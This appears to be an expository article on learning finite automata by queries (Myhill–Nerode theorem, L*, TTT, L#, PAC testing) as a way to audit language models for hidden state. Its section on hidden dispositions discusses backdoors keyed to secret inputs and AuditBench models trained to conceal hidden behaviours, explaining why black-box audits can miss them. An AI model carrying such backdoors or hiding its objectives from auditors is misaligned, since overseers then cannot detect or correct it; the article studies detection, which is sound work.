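# Learning finite automata from language models by queries, as a test for hidden state

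## What does it mean to find a system's states from its behaviour alone?

In automata learning, a branch of computer science, a learner sends chosen inputs to a system whose internals it cannot see, records the outputs, and builds the smallest finite-state machine that gives the same outputs for those inputs. Engineers have long used this method on communication protocols and control software, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. The best-known algorithm for it is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

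Something early in a conversation may change what a language model does much later, and an auditor who can only send messages wants to know what the model has carried forward. Whether an automaton built from the model's answers can show this depends on what "state" means. Automata theory has had an exact definition of the term since the 1950s.

### Strings, machines and language models

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols, and the empty string ε has none. A language is any set of strings. If x and z are strings, xz is x followed by z, where x is the prefix and z is the suffix.

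A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. A table gives the next state for every pair of current state and symbol. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves as the table directs, and accepts the string if it stops in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott pictured such a machine as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a question and presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no. They did not specify the machine's inner workings. They wrote that a real machine might have billions of internal states, but the theory required only that the number be finite.

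The latch is a small machine of this kind. Its alphabet has three symbols: n for an ordinary message, k for a key, and r for a request. The latch accepts a string if the string ends in r and contains an earlier k. So it accepts kr and nknnr, and it rejects r, nnr and krn. It is like a toy chatbot that grants a restricted request if a certain phrase has appeared anywhere earlier in the conversation.

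A language model also reads strings. Its symbols are tokens, the short chunks into which software cuts a text. On the definition in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), a language model is a probability distribution p over all finite strings. In use, though, the model works one token at a time, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) connects the two views through the prefix probability P(x), the chance that a string drawn from p begins with x. After the prefix x, the next symbol is a with probability P(xa)/P(x), and the string stops there with probability p(x)/P(x). Multiplying the steps gives the whole string's probability back:

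p(abc) = p(a | ε) · p(b | a) · p(c | ab) · p(end | abc)

Next-symbol distributions do not always define a probability distribution over finite strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with two symbols, a and b, in which only another b can follow a b. Each next-symbol distribution sums to one, but a string that contains a b never ends, so the probabilities of the finite strings sum to less than one. The next-symbol view is still convenient for someone sending queries. It treats a language model as a function that takes a prefix and returns a probability distribution over the next token, with an end marker among the tokens. An auditor needs to be able to choose prefixes freely, and a trained network computes this function for any prefix that fits in its context, including prefixes it would almost never write itself.

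### What comes back from a query

The least informative answer a system can give to a query is a bare accept or reject. A spam filter gives this answer directly, but with a chatbot the auditor has to derive it from the replies, for instance by marking each one as granting or refusing the request. The classical theory assumes queries with this kind of answer, called membership queries.

Auditors of language models more often get sampled text. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained to have hidden behaviours, the investigator's default tool sends a message, with an optional system prompt, and returns the reply. This is similar to the access most commercial interfaces offer. Each reply is one draw from a distribution, so the same prefix can produce different replies. Different replies to two prefixes are therefore weak evidence that the prefixes lead to different states.

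Token probabilities give more information, since a single query returns the next-token distribution itself. Policy writers disagree somewhat about how to classify them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as querying a model and observing its outputs without inspecting weights, activations or intermediate computations, and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count log-probabilities as grey-box access, the level above black-box. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank access to language models from reply text to word probabilities to hidden layers. For automata learning, the important distinction is between answers to strings and measurements taken inside the machine.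 A token probability is an answer to a string, so it counts as black-box access, even though an auditor may have to negotiate for it.

All of this assumes that the auditor can reset the system to its starting state, because comparing two prefixes requires running each from the beginning many times, with different suffixes. Opening a new conversation resets an ordinary chatbot, but not a system that keeps notes between conversations. Such a system may start in a different state the second time it receives the same string.

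### When two histories count as the same

A distinguishing suffix for two strings x and y is a string z such that the system accepts exactly one of xz and yz. If there is no such z, then x and y are Myhill–Nerode equivalent, so no further input would reveal which of the two the system had read.

This is a true equivalence relation. Every prefix is equivalent to itself, and the order of the two makes no difference. If no suffix separates x from y and none separates y from w, then for every z the answers on xz, yz and wz all agree, so no suffix separates x from w. The relation therefore cuts the set of all prefixes into non-overlapping classes, and each class is a behavioural state. (The last of these properties, transitivity, looks harmless with yes-or-no answers. It fails as soon as "same answer" becomes "nearly the same probability".)

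The latch's classes can be worked out by hand. Take any prefix x and add a suffix z. If z is empty, the answer is whether the latch accepts x. If z has at least one symbol, the latch accepts xz exactly when z ends in r and a k appears before that final r, in either x or z, so all that matters about x is whether it contains a k. Whether x contains a k and whether the latch accepts x therefore determine the answer for every suffix. The latch never accepts a prefix without a k, so only three combinations of these facts are possible.

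| Behavioural state | Prefixes in it | Answer now | After n | After k | After r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | no k yet: ε, n, r, nnr | reject | Locked | Open | Locked |
| Open | a k, and the last symbol is n or k: k, kn, krn | reject | Open | Open | Granted |
| Granted | a k, and the last symbol is r: kr, nknr | accept | Open | Open | Granted |

The suffix r separates Locked from Open because the latch rejects r and accepts kr. The empty suffix separates Locked from Granted because the latch rejects ε and accepts kr. The empty suffix also separates Open from Granted, and no other suffix does, since those two states have identical moves in the table.

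The latch has three states, although it stores only a single bit, key or no key. Open and Granted differ only in their current answer. An auditor who looked only at what happens after at least one more message would merge them and find two states. The number of states therefore depends partly on what the auditor counts as an answer.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if its Myhill–Nerode relation has finitely many classes. The smallest DFA for a regular language has one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states. Nerode published one version of the theorem in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Rabin and Scott first published Myhill's version, with his permission, alongside a simplified form of Nerode's.

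Suppose a DFA with N states accepts the language, and the prefixes x and y lead it to the same state. Then for any suffix z, xz and yz also lead to the same state, so the DFA accepts both or rejects both, and x and y are equivalent. Prefixes from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so there are at most N classes. Trevisan and Williams (2017), in *Notes on State Minimization*, use this to find a lower bound on the number of states. If every two strings in a set have a distinguishing suffix, any DFA for the language needs at least as many states as there are strings in the set. For the latch, ε, k and kr form such a set, so any DFA for it needs at least three states.

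The other direction builds a machine from the classes. Let [x] be the class of x. The machine has one state for each class and starts in [ε]. The state [x] is accepting if x is in the language, and reading the symbol a moves the machine from [x] to [xa]. This move must not depend on which member of the class we pick. If x and y are equivalent but some suffix z separated xa from ya, then az would separate x from y, a contradiction. So appending a symbol preserves equivalence, which makes the equivalence a congruence, and the moves are well defined. After reading any string x the machine is in [x], so it accepts x exactly when x is in the language. It has as many states as there are classes, and by the first half of the proof no machine for the language can have fewer.

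The smallest DFA for a language is unique except for the names of its states. By the theorem, it has exactly as many states as there are equivalence classes. All the prefixes that lead to one state lie in one class, and every class needs its own state, so the strings that reach a given state are exactly one equivalence class, as stated in the course notes *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*. The classes also determine the start state, the accepting states and the moves between states. Two auditors who each find the true minimal DFA of the same system have therefore found the same machine, whatever methods they used and whatever they called the states. This guarantee is unusual for a method that works from outside a system, and it accounts for most of the interest of the approach.

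Myhill's own relation is finer than Nerode's. It treats x and y as equivalent only if zxw and zyw get the same answer for every z in front and every w behind. Rabin and Scott noted that this can produce far more classes, up to N to the power N for a machine with N states. For the latch it produces five, with ε, n, k, r and kr as representatives. The strings ε and n, for example, are both Locked, but putting kr in front of them distinguishes them, because the latch accepts kr and rejects krn. An auditor who wants to know what the system has retained from a history only appends to that history, so Nerode's relation is the relevant one.

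A simple rule can require many states, because the number of behavioural states measures how many differences in the past still affect the answers, not how complicated the rule is. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (Malkin, 2024) considers strings of 0s and 1s whose n-th symbol from the end is 1. The minimal DFA for this rule has 2ⁿ states (1,024 for n = 10), because any two different strings of length n have a distinguishing suffix. For strings with equally many 0s and 1s, no finite number of states is enough. The prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on all fall into separate classes, because each needs a different number of 1s to complete it.

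### Every suffix, and the suffixes one can try

Because the definition covers all suffixes, showing that two prefixes lead to different states is easier than showing that they lead to the same one. An auditor can show a difference by adding one suffix to both prefixes and getting two different answers, but would have to test infinitely many suffixes to show that the states are the same.

If one knows how many states the machine has, a finite set of suffixes is enough to tell them apart. Trevisan and Williams prove that if any suffix separates two states of a DFA with N states, then some suffix of length at most N − 1 does. The empty suffix sorts the states into at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Allowing suffixes one symbol longer either splits some group further or changes nothing, and once an increase in length changes nothing, no further increase will. There can never be more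 than N groups, so the splitting ends by length N − 1. For the latch, this bound is two symbols, though one is enough. The auditor of a language model isn't given N, and so can't compute the bound.

With too few suffixes, the groups may not behave like states. Testing the latch with only the empty suffix gives two groups, accepted strings and rejected strings, and both ε and k are in the rejected group. Appending r to each gives one rejected string and one accepted string, so reading r does not lead from the rejected group to a single group. Much of the power of Angluin's algorithm comes from detecting such failures and adding a suffix to repair them.

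Some recent work starts from a restricted set of tests. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, studies an agent acting in an environment it can only partly observe, and treats two histories as the same when no controller from a fixed family, with limited memory and a limited horizon, could tell them apart by acting and observing. For each family there is again a unique smallest set of classes. A larger family of controllers can split those classes but never merge them. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, similarly treat two inputs to a language model as equivalent if the model's observed behaviour is the same for both in every context in a chosen set. The analyst chooses both the contexts and which features of the behaviour to observe. Park and Choi cite automata as a precedent and state explicitly that they are not making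 a claim about how language models are built.

So a finding that certain histories lead to the same state holds only for the suffixes tested and the way the answers were read. Omitting this qualification is probably the easiest mistake to make with a recovered automaton.

### Three things "hidden state" can mean

People who worry about hidden state in language models mean at least three different things by it, and an audit that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

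The behavioural state is the class of histories just defined. It is hidden in the mild sense that it cannot be read from any single reply. The latch rejects after both k and n, and only a later r distinguishes the two histories. An audit for behavioural states would have to produce the full table: a list of the states, a history that leads to each, a distinguishing suffix for every pair, and the moves between them. It would also have to give some reason to think that the histories it merged belong together, which is the hardest part.

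The internal state is what the machine physically carries forward. In a recurrent network, which reads a text one symbol at a time while updating a fixed-length list of numbers, it is that list. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is the stored record of the context so far. If a suffix separates two prefixes, a deterministic machine must have been in different internal states after them, because from the same state it would have responded to the suffix in the same way. But different internal states need not produce different behaviour. A latch could keep an exact count of the keys it has seen, never use the count, and behave like any other latch. Likewise, a transformer's stored context differs after n and nn, though both prefixes leave the latch in the same state. A claim about internal state therefore requires looking inside the machine and showing which measurable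 feature corresponds to Locked or Open. Such access can matter a good deal. When Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies told by four large language models, they found that access to one hidden layer was crucial, while extra queries and a bigger detector helped modestly.

The third meaning is a disposition that shows only under rare inputs, such as a backdoor that waits for a password, or an objective that the model acts on in one odd kind of situation. The theorem applies to it as to any other disposition: if some input brings it out, some suffix separates the histories involved, and the minimal automaton has states for it. But the chance of running into such an input can be very small. If the latch's key is replaced by a secret sequence of ten symbols from the same three-letter alphabet, the minimal DFA is still small, with twelve states: ten that track progress through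 the key, then Open and Granted. Yet no suffix shorter than ten symbols separates the empty prefix from the prefix that consists of the key's first symbol, and only one of the 59,049 ten-symbol suffixes does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible keys of just three tokens.

An audit for a disposition like this would have to produce an input that triggers it, or an argument that no input in some stated set does. A long run of unremarkable answers provides neither. The auditor also can't count on asking the model directly, since the models in *AuditBench*, which went through adversarial training after they acquired their hidden behaviours, rarely disclose them. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. One game can't show that the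 API team's task was impossible, because the team may never have sent the right string.

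## How does Angluin's algorithm recover the minimal automaton?

The Myhill–Nerode theorem defines a system's states by the results of appending every suffix to every prefix, which would take infinitely many tests to check. L*, the algorithm in Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), finds the minimal automaton with those states after finitely many queries, provided that the learner can also ask whether its current guess is right.

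### A teacher who answers two kinds of query

The learner is a program that starts with only the alphabet, and the teacher is whatever answers its queries. Besides membership queries, the learner can make equivalence queries, in which it sends the teacher a DFA, its hypothesis automaton. The teacher either answers yes or returns a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the system differ.

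Membership queries alone can't identify the language because, as lecturers at the University of Warsaw point out, infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of answers. Equivalence queries alone would eventually be enough, since the learner could propose every DFA in turn, but this could take a very large number of queries. Angluin later proved that neither kind of query alone lets a learner find every DFA with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem.

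If a teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without giving counterexamples, no learner can guarantee success with polynomially many queries, as *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) proves. The proof uses languages that contain a single string of length n. A DFA with n + 2 states accepts such a language, but an adversarial teacher can keep answering no, and each no rules out at most one candidate string. The latch with a secret ten-symbol key poses the same problem. A counterexample would reveal the key, but an auditor has no teacher who can supply one.

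### The observation table

L* stores the system's answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the entry for prefix x and suffix e is the system's answer on xe. The learner maintains a set S of prefixes, which are candidates for states, and a set E of suffixes. The table has a row for every prefix in S and every one-symbol extension of those prefixes. The extensions are included to determine where each move leads. At the start, S and E each contain only the empty string ε.

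Two prefixes with the same row have behaved alike on every suffix tried so far, so the learner provisionally treats them as one state. The table has to pass two checks before the learner can build an automaton from it.

A table is closed if the row of every extension is also the row of some prefix in S. If it isn't closed, some extension leads to a state that the learner doesn't have yet, and the learner adds that extension to S.

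A table is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in S have the same row, their extensions by the same symbol also have the same row. If x and y have the same row but xa and ya differ under some suffix e, then ae separates x from y, so the learner adds ae to E. The learner had to make this repair for the latch when the empty suffix was the only test.

Once the table is closed and consistent, it defines an automaton. The states are the distinct rows of the prefixes in S, and the start state is the row of ε. A state accepts if its entry under the suffix ε is accept. Reading the symbol a moves the automaton from the row of x to the row of xa.

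This automaton reproduces every answer in the table. S contains all prefixes of its members, so reading a string in S leads to that string's row. E contains all suffixes of its members, and the answer for x followed by ae is also the answer for xa followed by e. One can therefore move symbols from the suffix to the prefix, one at a time, until the suffix is ε. The automaton gives the right answer in that case because its accepting states are chosen to match the table's answers for ε.

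### L* on the latch

The latch accepts a string if it ends in r and contains an earlier k. The learner begins with four membership queries.

| Prefix | In S? | followed by ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | reject |
| n | no | reject |
| k | no | reject |
| r | no | reject |

All the rows are the same, so the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has a single state and rejects everything. The learner sends it as an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample kr.

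L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, which now contains ε, k and kr. Six of the extensions are new, so L* makes six more queries.

| Prefix | In S? | followed by ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | reject |
| k | yes | reject |
| kr | yes | accept |
| n | no | reject |
| r | no | reject |
| kn | no | reject |
| kk | no | reject |
| krn | no | reject |
| krk | no | reject |
| krr | no | accept |

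The table is closed, since both possible rows occur in S, but it isn't consistent. The prefixes ε and k have the same row, while their extensions r and kr have different rows. So the learner adds the suffix r, which creates a column of ten entries. It already has the answers on r, kr and krr, so filling the column takes seven queries.

| Prefix | In S? | followed by ε | followed by r | Behavioural state |
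|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | reject | reject | Locked |
| k | yes | reject | accept | Open |
| kr | yes | accept | accept | Granted |
| n | no | reject | reject | Locked |
| r | no | reject | reject | Locked |
| kn | no | reject | accept | Open |
| kk | no | reject | accept | Open |
| krn | no | reject | accept | Open |
| krk | no | reject | accept | Open |
| krr | no | accept | accept | Granted |

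The three prefixes in S now have different rows, and every extension has the same row as one of them. The learner proposes a DFA with three states, and the teacher accepts it. Its states and moves are the same as those worked out by hand in the previous section. The run took 17 distinct membership queries and two equivalence queries. The learner has only the rows, and the names in the last column are for the reader.

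### Why there are never too many states

If two prefixes have different rows, the system has answered differently after some suffix in E. Because of this distinguishing suffix, the two prefixes lead to different behavioural states. Each state of the hypothesis is a distinct row, so the hypothesis never has more states than the minimal DFA.

An auditor who stops L* at any point can defend every state found so far by producing, for each pair of states, a suffix that separates them. The evidence for merging prefixes is weaker. In the final table, ε and n have the same row because they agree on the two suffixes tested, and only the teacher's yes to the equivalence query establishes that they agree on all suffixes.

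The same invariant shows that L* stops. The table can have at most N distinct rows, where N is the number of states of the minimal DFA, and every repair adds at least one. To close the table, the learner adds an extension whose row differs from that of every prefix in S, and to make it consistent, the learner adds a suffix that distinguishes two rows that were equal.

A counterexample c also forces a new row. Once the learner adds c to S, the table contains the right answer for c. If the suffixes stayed the same and no new row appeared, the table would yield the same hypothesis as before. That hypothesis would have to reproduce every answer in the table, including the one for c, but it was wrong about c.

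The first hypothesis has at least one state, so the teacher can return at most N − 1 counterexamples. After that, the learner has N states and the hypothesis must be correct, because another counterexample would produce more than N distinct rows, which is impossible. The final answer needs no separate proof of correctness because, as Wissmann observes, the process can end only when the teacher accepts the hypothesis. Learning the latch took one counterexample, although the bound allows two, because kr exposed Open and Granted together.

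### Counting the queries

Let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every column after the first adds a row, so there are at most N columns. S starts with one prefix, gains at most N − 1 through closing the table, and gains at most m from each of at most N − 1 counterexamples. That makes at most N + m(N − 1) prefixes in S. Each of them has s extensions, so the table has at most

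N · (1 + s · (N + m(N − 1)))

entries, which grows in proportion to smN². For the latch, with N = 3, s = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 66, well above the 17 queries that the learner needed.

The factor s matters little for a three-letter alphabet but a lot for a language model. If the latch had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three states and two suffixes would require about 300,000 queries, because the learner tries every token in every state. An auditor would first have to group messages into a few kinds. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) describe how their open-source library of learning algorithms can automate this grouping by treating input symbols as interchangeable until their behaviour differs.

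### Binary search on the counterexample

The original L* is wasteful with long counterexamples because it stores every prefix and then explores every extension of each one. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough. The blog post *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* clearly explains their version, in which S contains exactly one prefix per state.

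Given a counterexample c of length m, the learner builds a string for each i from 0 to m by replacing the first i symbols of c with the stored prefix of the state that the hypothesis reaches after those symbols. It then queries the system on each string. At i = 0 the string is c itself, so the answer is the system's answer on c. At i = m only a stored prefix is left, and the hypothesis agrees with the system on stored prefixes, so the answer is what the hypothesis predicted for c. These two answers differ because c is a counterexample, so the answer must change between some i and i + 1.

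At that point the hypothesis has a wrong transition. On reading the symbol a, it goes from the state with stored prefix u to the state with stored prefix u′, but the system answers differently on uav and u′v, where v is the rest of c. So v separates ua from u′, and adding v to E makes ua a new state. Binary search finds such a change in about log₂ m queries, or about ten for a counterexample of a thousand symbols. It works even if the answer changes several times, because it only needs the two ends to have different answers.

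Suppose the latch's teacher had returned nnknnnnr instead of kr. The first hypothesis has one state, whose stored prefix is ε, so replacing symbols means deleting them.

| Symbols deleted | String sent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | nnnr | reject |
| 2 | knnnnr | accept |
| 3 | nnnnr | reject |

Removing k changes the answer, so the suffix nnnnr separates k from ε. The learner finishes after 21 distinct membership queries in total. The original L* would add all eight non-empty prefixes of the counterexample to S and need 47.

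With this change the number of membership queries grows as sN² + N log m. The learner also no longer needs the consistency check, because no two stored prefixes ever have the same row. However, E no longer contains all suffixes of its members, so the hypothesis may contradict an answer the learner already has. The learner can use such a contradiction as a counterexample without making an equivalence query.

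### Discrimination trees and TTT

The table has an entry for every suffix in every row, even when one suffix is enough to identify the state. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Each inner node has a suffix, and each leaf is a state. To find the state a prefix leads to, the learner starts at the root, asks about the prefix followed by that node's suffix, and takes the branch that matches the answer. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

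In the tree for the latch, the root has the suffix ε. An accept leads to the leaf Granted, and a reject leads to a node with the suffix r, whose branches end in Open and Locked. The prefix krr reaches Granted after one query, so the learner never sends krrr. This saves only one query on such a small machine (16 instead of 17), but the saving grows with the number of columns a table would have had.

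Long suffixes remain a problem. In the example above, the learner would keep appending nnnnr to new prefixes, although r would be enough. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) illustrates the problem with a file that a program can write to only if someone has changed its access mode. As with the latch's key, changing the mode has no visible effect until much later. A monitor watching normal use might report a counterexample of fifteen operations, of which only three matter: changing the mode, opening the file and writing to it.

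TTT treats a suffix taken from a counterexample as temporary, then looks for a replacement made of one symbol followed by a suffix that is already permanent. In the latch, reading r takes Locked to a rejecting state and Open to an accepting one, and the permanent suffix ε distinguishes those two states. So r followed by ε, or simply r, can replace nnnnr. Once TTT has made all its replacements, its data structures look as if the teacher had supplied the short counterexample. TTT is named after its three data structures, which are two trees and a trie (a tree that stores strings). Their total size grows linearly, which Isberner and colleagues show is the best possible.

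### Apartness and L#

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that records every string sent and every output received in one branching tree. Two nodes of the tree are apart if the learner has run the same inputs from both and seen different outputs. Later observations can't undo apartness, though they can separate nodes that have looked the same so far.

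The learner maintains a set of nodes, called the basis, that are all apart from one another, and looks at the nodes one symbol beyond it. If one of these nodes is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis. If two basis nodes could still match it, the learner takes the inputs that separated those two and runs them from this node. The two basis nodes gave different outputs, so this node must differ from at least one of them, and every such query eliminates a candidate. When each node beyond the basis has one candidate left, the learner proposes a hypothesis.

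L# works with Mealy machines, which attach an output to each move instead of marking states as accepting. The latch has only two states in this form, because Open and Granted have identical moves. L# finds them with ten output queries and two equivalence queries, again with kr as the counterexample. (An output query returns the outputs along a whole string.)

In general L# needs on the order of sN² + N log m output queries, the same as TTT and the Rivest–Schapire version. Wissmann has since proved an explicit bound in the proof assistant Agda. For a Mealy machine with N states, L# needs at most

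(s + 1) · N · (N + 1) + (N + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together. The bound holds even if the teacher returns only the last output of each string.

The savings from L#, then, are mostly in practice. Vaandrager and colleagues tested it on models of the SSH, TCP and TLS protocols and of bank cards, the largest with 66 states and 13 inputs, and it needed only between sN and 4sN output queries. The best version chooses each input based on the outputs so far. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) had already used this idea in a learner with the same worst-case bounds. But when they also counted the strings used to test hypotheses, all the algorithms had similar totals. Their prototype could not handle a larger model, with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, because the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

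### How much faster could a learner be?

Probably not by much in the worst case. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, construct a family of machines in which (s − 1)⌊N/2⌋ of the moves can each lead to any of ⌈N/2⌉ states. To pin down one such move, a learner may need ⌈N/2⌉ − 1 output queries or one equivalence query. So for every learner, with Q output queries and C counterexamples in the worst case,

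Q + (⌈N/2⌉ − 1) · C ≥ (s − 1) · ⌊N/2⌋ · (⌈N/2⌉ − 1).

For 100 states and 10 inputs, a learner that receives 99 counterexamples still needs at least 17,199 output queries. Wissmann's upper bound for L#, with counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, is 112,111 queries. The number the best possible learner needs lies between these bounds. Kruger and colleagues also prove that L# can need N − 1 counterexamples and that its query count must grow with log m. Whether every learner's query count must grow with log m is still open.

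Recent speed-ups come from giving the learner more information. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, adapt L# to systems in which one error is followed only by further errors, as when a server closes a connection. The learner can skip everything after the first error. Learning is about ten times faster if the learner has a little prior knowledge of which inputs cause errors, and orders of magnitude faster if it has a lot. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, use the fact that many parsers report whether a rejected string could still be extended into a valid one. They prove that this information always reduces the number of queries if some rejected strings cannot be. It would not help with the latch, because appending kr makes any string acceptable.

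Missing information has the opposite effect. Some strings may get no verdict, for instance when a chatbot neither grants nor refuses a request. The learner then looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with every verdict it can get. *An L^# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) gives a bound for this task on the order of sN · 2^(sN log N) membership queries. With three states and three symbols, that expression equals 177,147. This is only an upper bound, but an auditor would benefit from a classifier that always gives a verdict.

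### What the proof assumes

The answers must be exact and repeatable. If the latch answered krrr wrongly just once, the row for krr would be accept, reject. No other prefix has that row, so L* would add a fourth state that the latch doesn't have. The guarantee against surplus states therefore no longer holds after one wrong answer, which matters for any system that samples its replies.

The learner also needs a reset before each query. Rivest and Schapire showed how to manage without one by using a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs identify the state the system ends in. But a homing sequence can't return the system to a state it can no longer reach. For example, once the latch has read a k, it returns to Locked only if the auditor resets it.

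The target must have finitely many states. On the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s, every hypothesis is wrong and every counterexample adds a state, so L* never stops. Wissmann compares this to a number-guessing game in which the answer is always "too low". However many guesses the player makes, they can't tell whether the secret number is very large or doesn't exist. Similarly, if the automaton is still growing when the auditor's budget runs out, the system may have infinitely many states, or finitely many but too many to learn within that budget.

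Finally, the proof assumes a teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Nobody can do that for a black box, and even Vaandrager and colleagues used random tests instead in their benchmarks.

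## How do you know that no state has been missed?

L* is guaranteed to have found every state only once a teacher accepts the hypothesis, and a neural network has no such teacher. An auditor has to replace the equivalence query with a weaker check, and the value of the recovered automaton depends largely on the check chosen.

### Comparing a network with an automaton

A program can easily check whether two DFAs accept the same strings by running both on the same inputs and recording each pair of states they reach together. If one has 10 states and the other 20, there are at most 200 pairs, so the search must end. It either finds a pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects, or proves that there is none.

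Such a search isn't possible for recurrent networks, even if the auditor has all the weights. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) study networks with a single hidden layer whose units output zero or a positive number. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether two such networks assign the same probability to every string.

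The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will stop. Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown how to run any program inside a recurrent network by storing the program's memory in the digits of the hidden numbers. Chen and colleagues build a network that reads strings of a single symbol, a, and runs one step of a chosen program per symbol. While the program is running, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. If the program stops, the probability of ending rises at that step to about 0.73. The network therefore behaves like a fair coin forever exactly when the program never stops, so a method for deciding whether a network always behaves like a fair coin would solve the halting problem.

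A fair coin can be modelled as an automaton with one state. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) use nearly the same construction in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network matches a given PDFA (a DFA in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol). No algorithm can compute the distance between the two either, because the distance is zero exactly when they match.

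Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for all of these networks, whether a network could do without its hidden units. A network without hidden units always gives the same next-symbol probabilities, so this is the same as deciding whether the network's hidden state ever affects its output.

The construction needs hidden numbers with unlimited digits. A real network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many internal states, and in principle an algorithm could compare it with an automaton. This doesn't help much in practice, because a hidden vector of 100 sixteen-bit numbers can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values, more than 10⁴⁸¹.

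Limiting the length of the strings also makes the question decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it remains hard, but for reasons that have limited bearing on networks. Their result for exact equivalence again uses a single symbol, so there are only m + 1 strings of length up to m to check. The problem counts as exponential because a few digits are enough to write down an enormous m. Their result for approximating the largest difference in probability uses a network with no memory. The difficulty there comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic, whereas L* produces only deterministic automata. For someone auditing a language model, the more pressing obstacle is the number of strings, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion strings of length two.

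### Testing on random strings

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows how a learner can use random tests in place of equivalence queries. The auditor chooses a probability distribution over strings, an error rate ε to tolerate and a probability δ of ending up with something worse. At the i-th equivalence query, the auditor draws

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

strings from the distribution, rounding up, and compares the system's answers with the hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and L* continues with it. If there is no disagreement, the auditor accepts the hypothesis.

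Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the distribution. A random string misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, so q independent strings all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). With the number of strings given above, this is at most δ/2^i in round i. The learner could accept a wrong hypothesis in any round, but the probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ.

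With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first round takes about 5,300 strings (1,000 × (4.605 + 0.693)), and each later round takes 693 more than the one before. A run with 100 rounds needs fewer than four million strings in total, which is practical for most systems. The formula does not depend on the size of the alphabet or the number of states.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted automaton disagrees with the system on less than a fraction ε of the strings drawn from the chosen distribution. Suppose the latch has a secret key of ten symbols and the auditor tests it on random strings of 50 symbols. The latch accepts such a string only if the key appears and the last symbol is a later r, which happens about once in 4,400 strings. An automaton that rejects everything therefore has an error rate of about 0.0002, well within the tolerance of 0.001. About three times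 in ten, the latch would reject all 5,300 test strings, and the auditor would accept a one-state automaton for a system with twelve states, even though the guarantee holds.

Angluin gives a starker example, in which the system accepts a single secret string of n bits. An exact learner may have to rule out the candidates one by one, but a learner can meet this kind of approximate guarantee, called a PAC guarantee, with a number of random samples proportional to n. If the secret string isn't among the samples, the learner may propose any other string that isn't among them. The answer is wrong, but neither string is likely enough under the distribution to matter.

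Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, had the same problem with small recurrent networks, using ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One network had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. Once a digit appears out of order, the string should be rejected whatever follows. In the first run, the extracted automaton instead returned to its start state, so it would accept the string if a correct 12345 came later. It had merged histories that a longer test would have separated. The pattern that exposes this mistake occurred in only 24 of 8,928 test strings, and the automaton passed the test.

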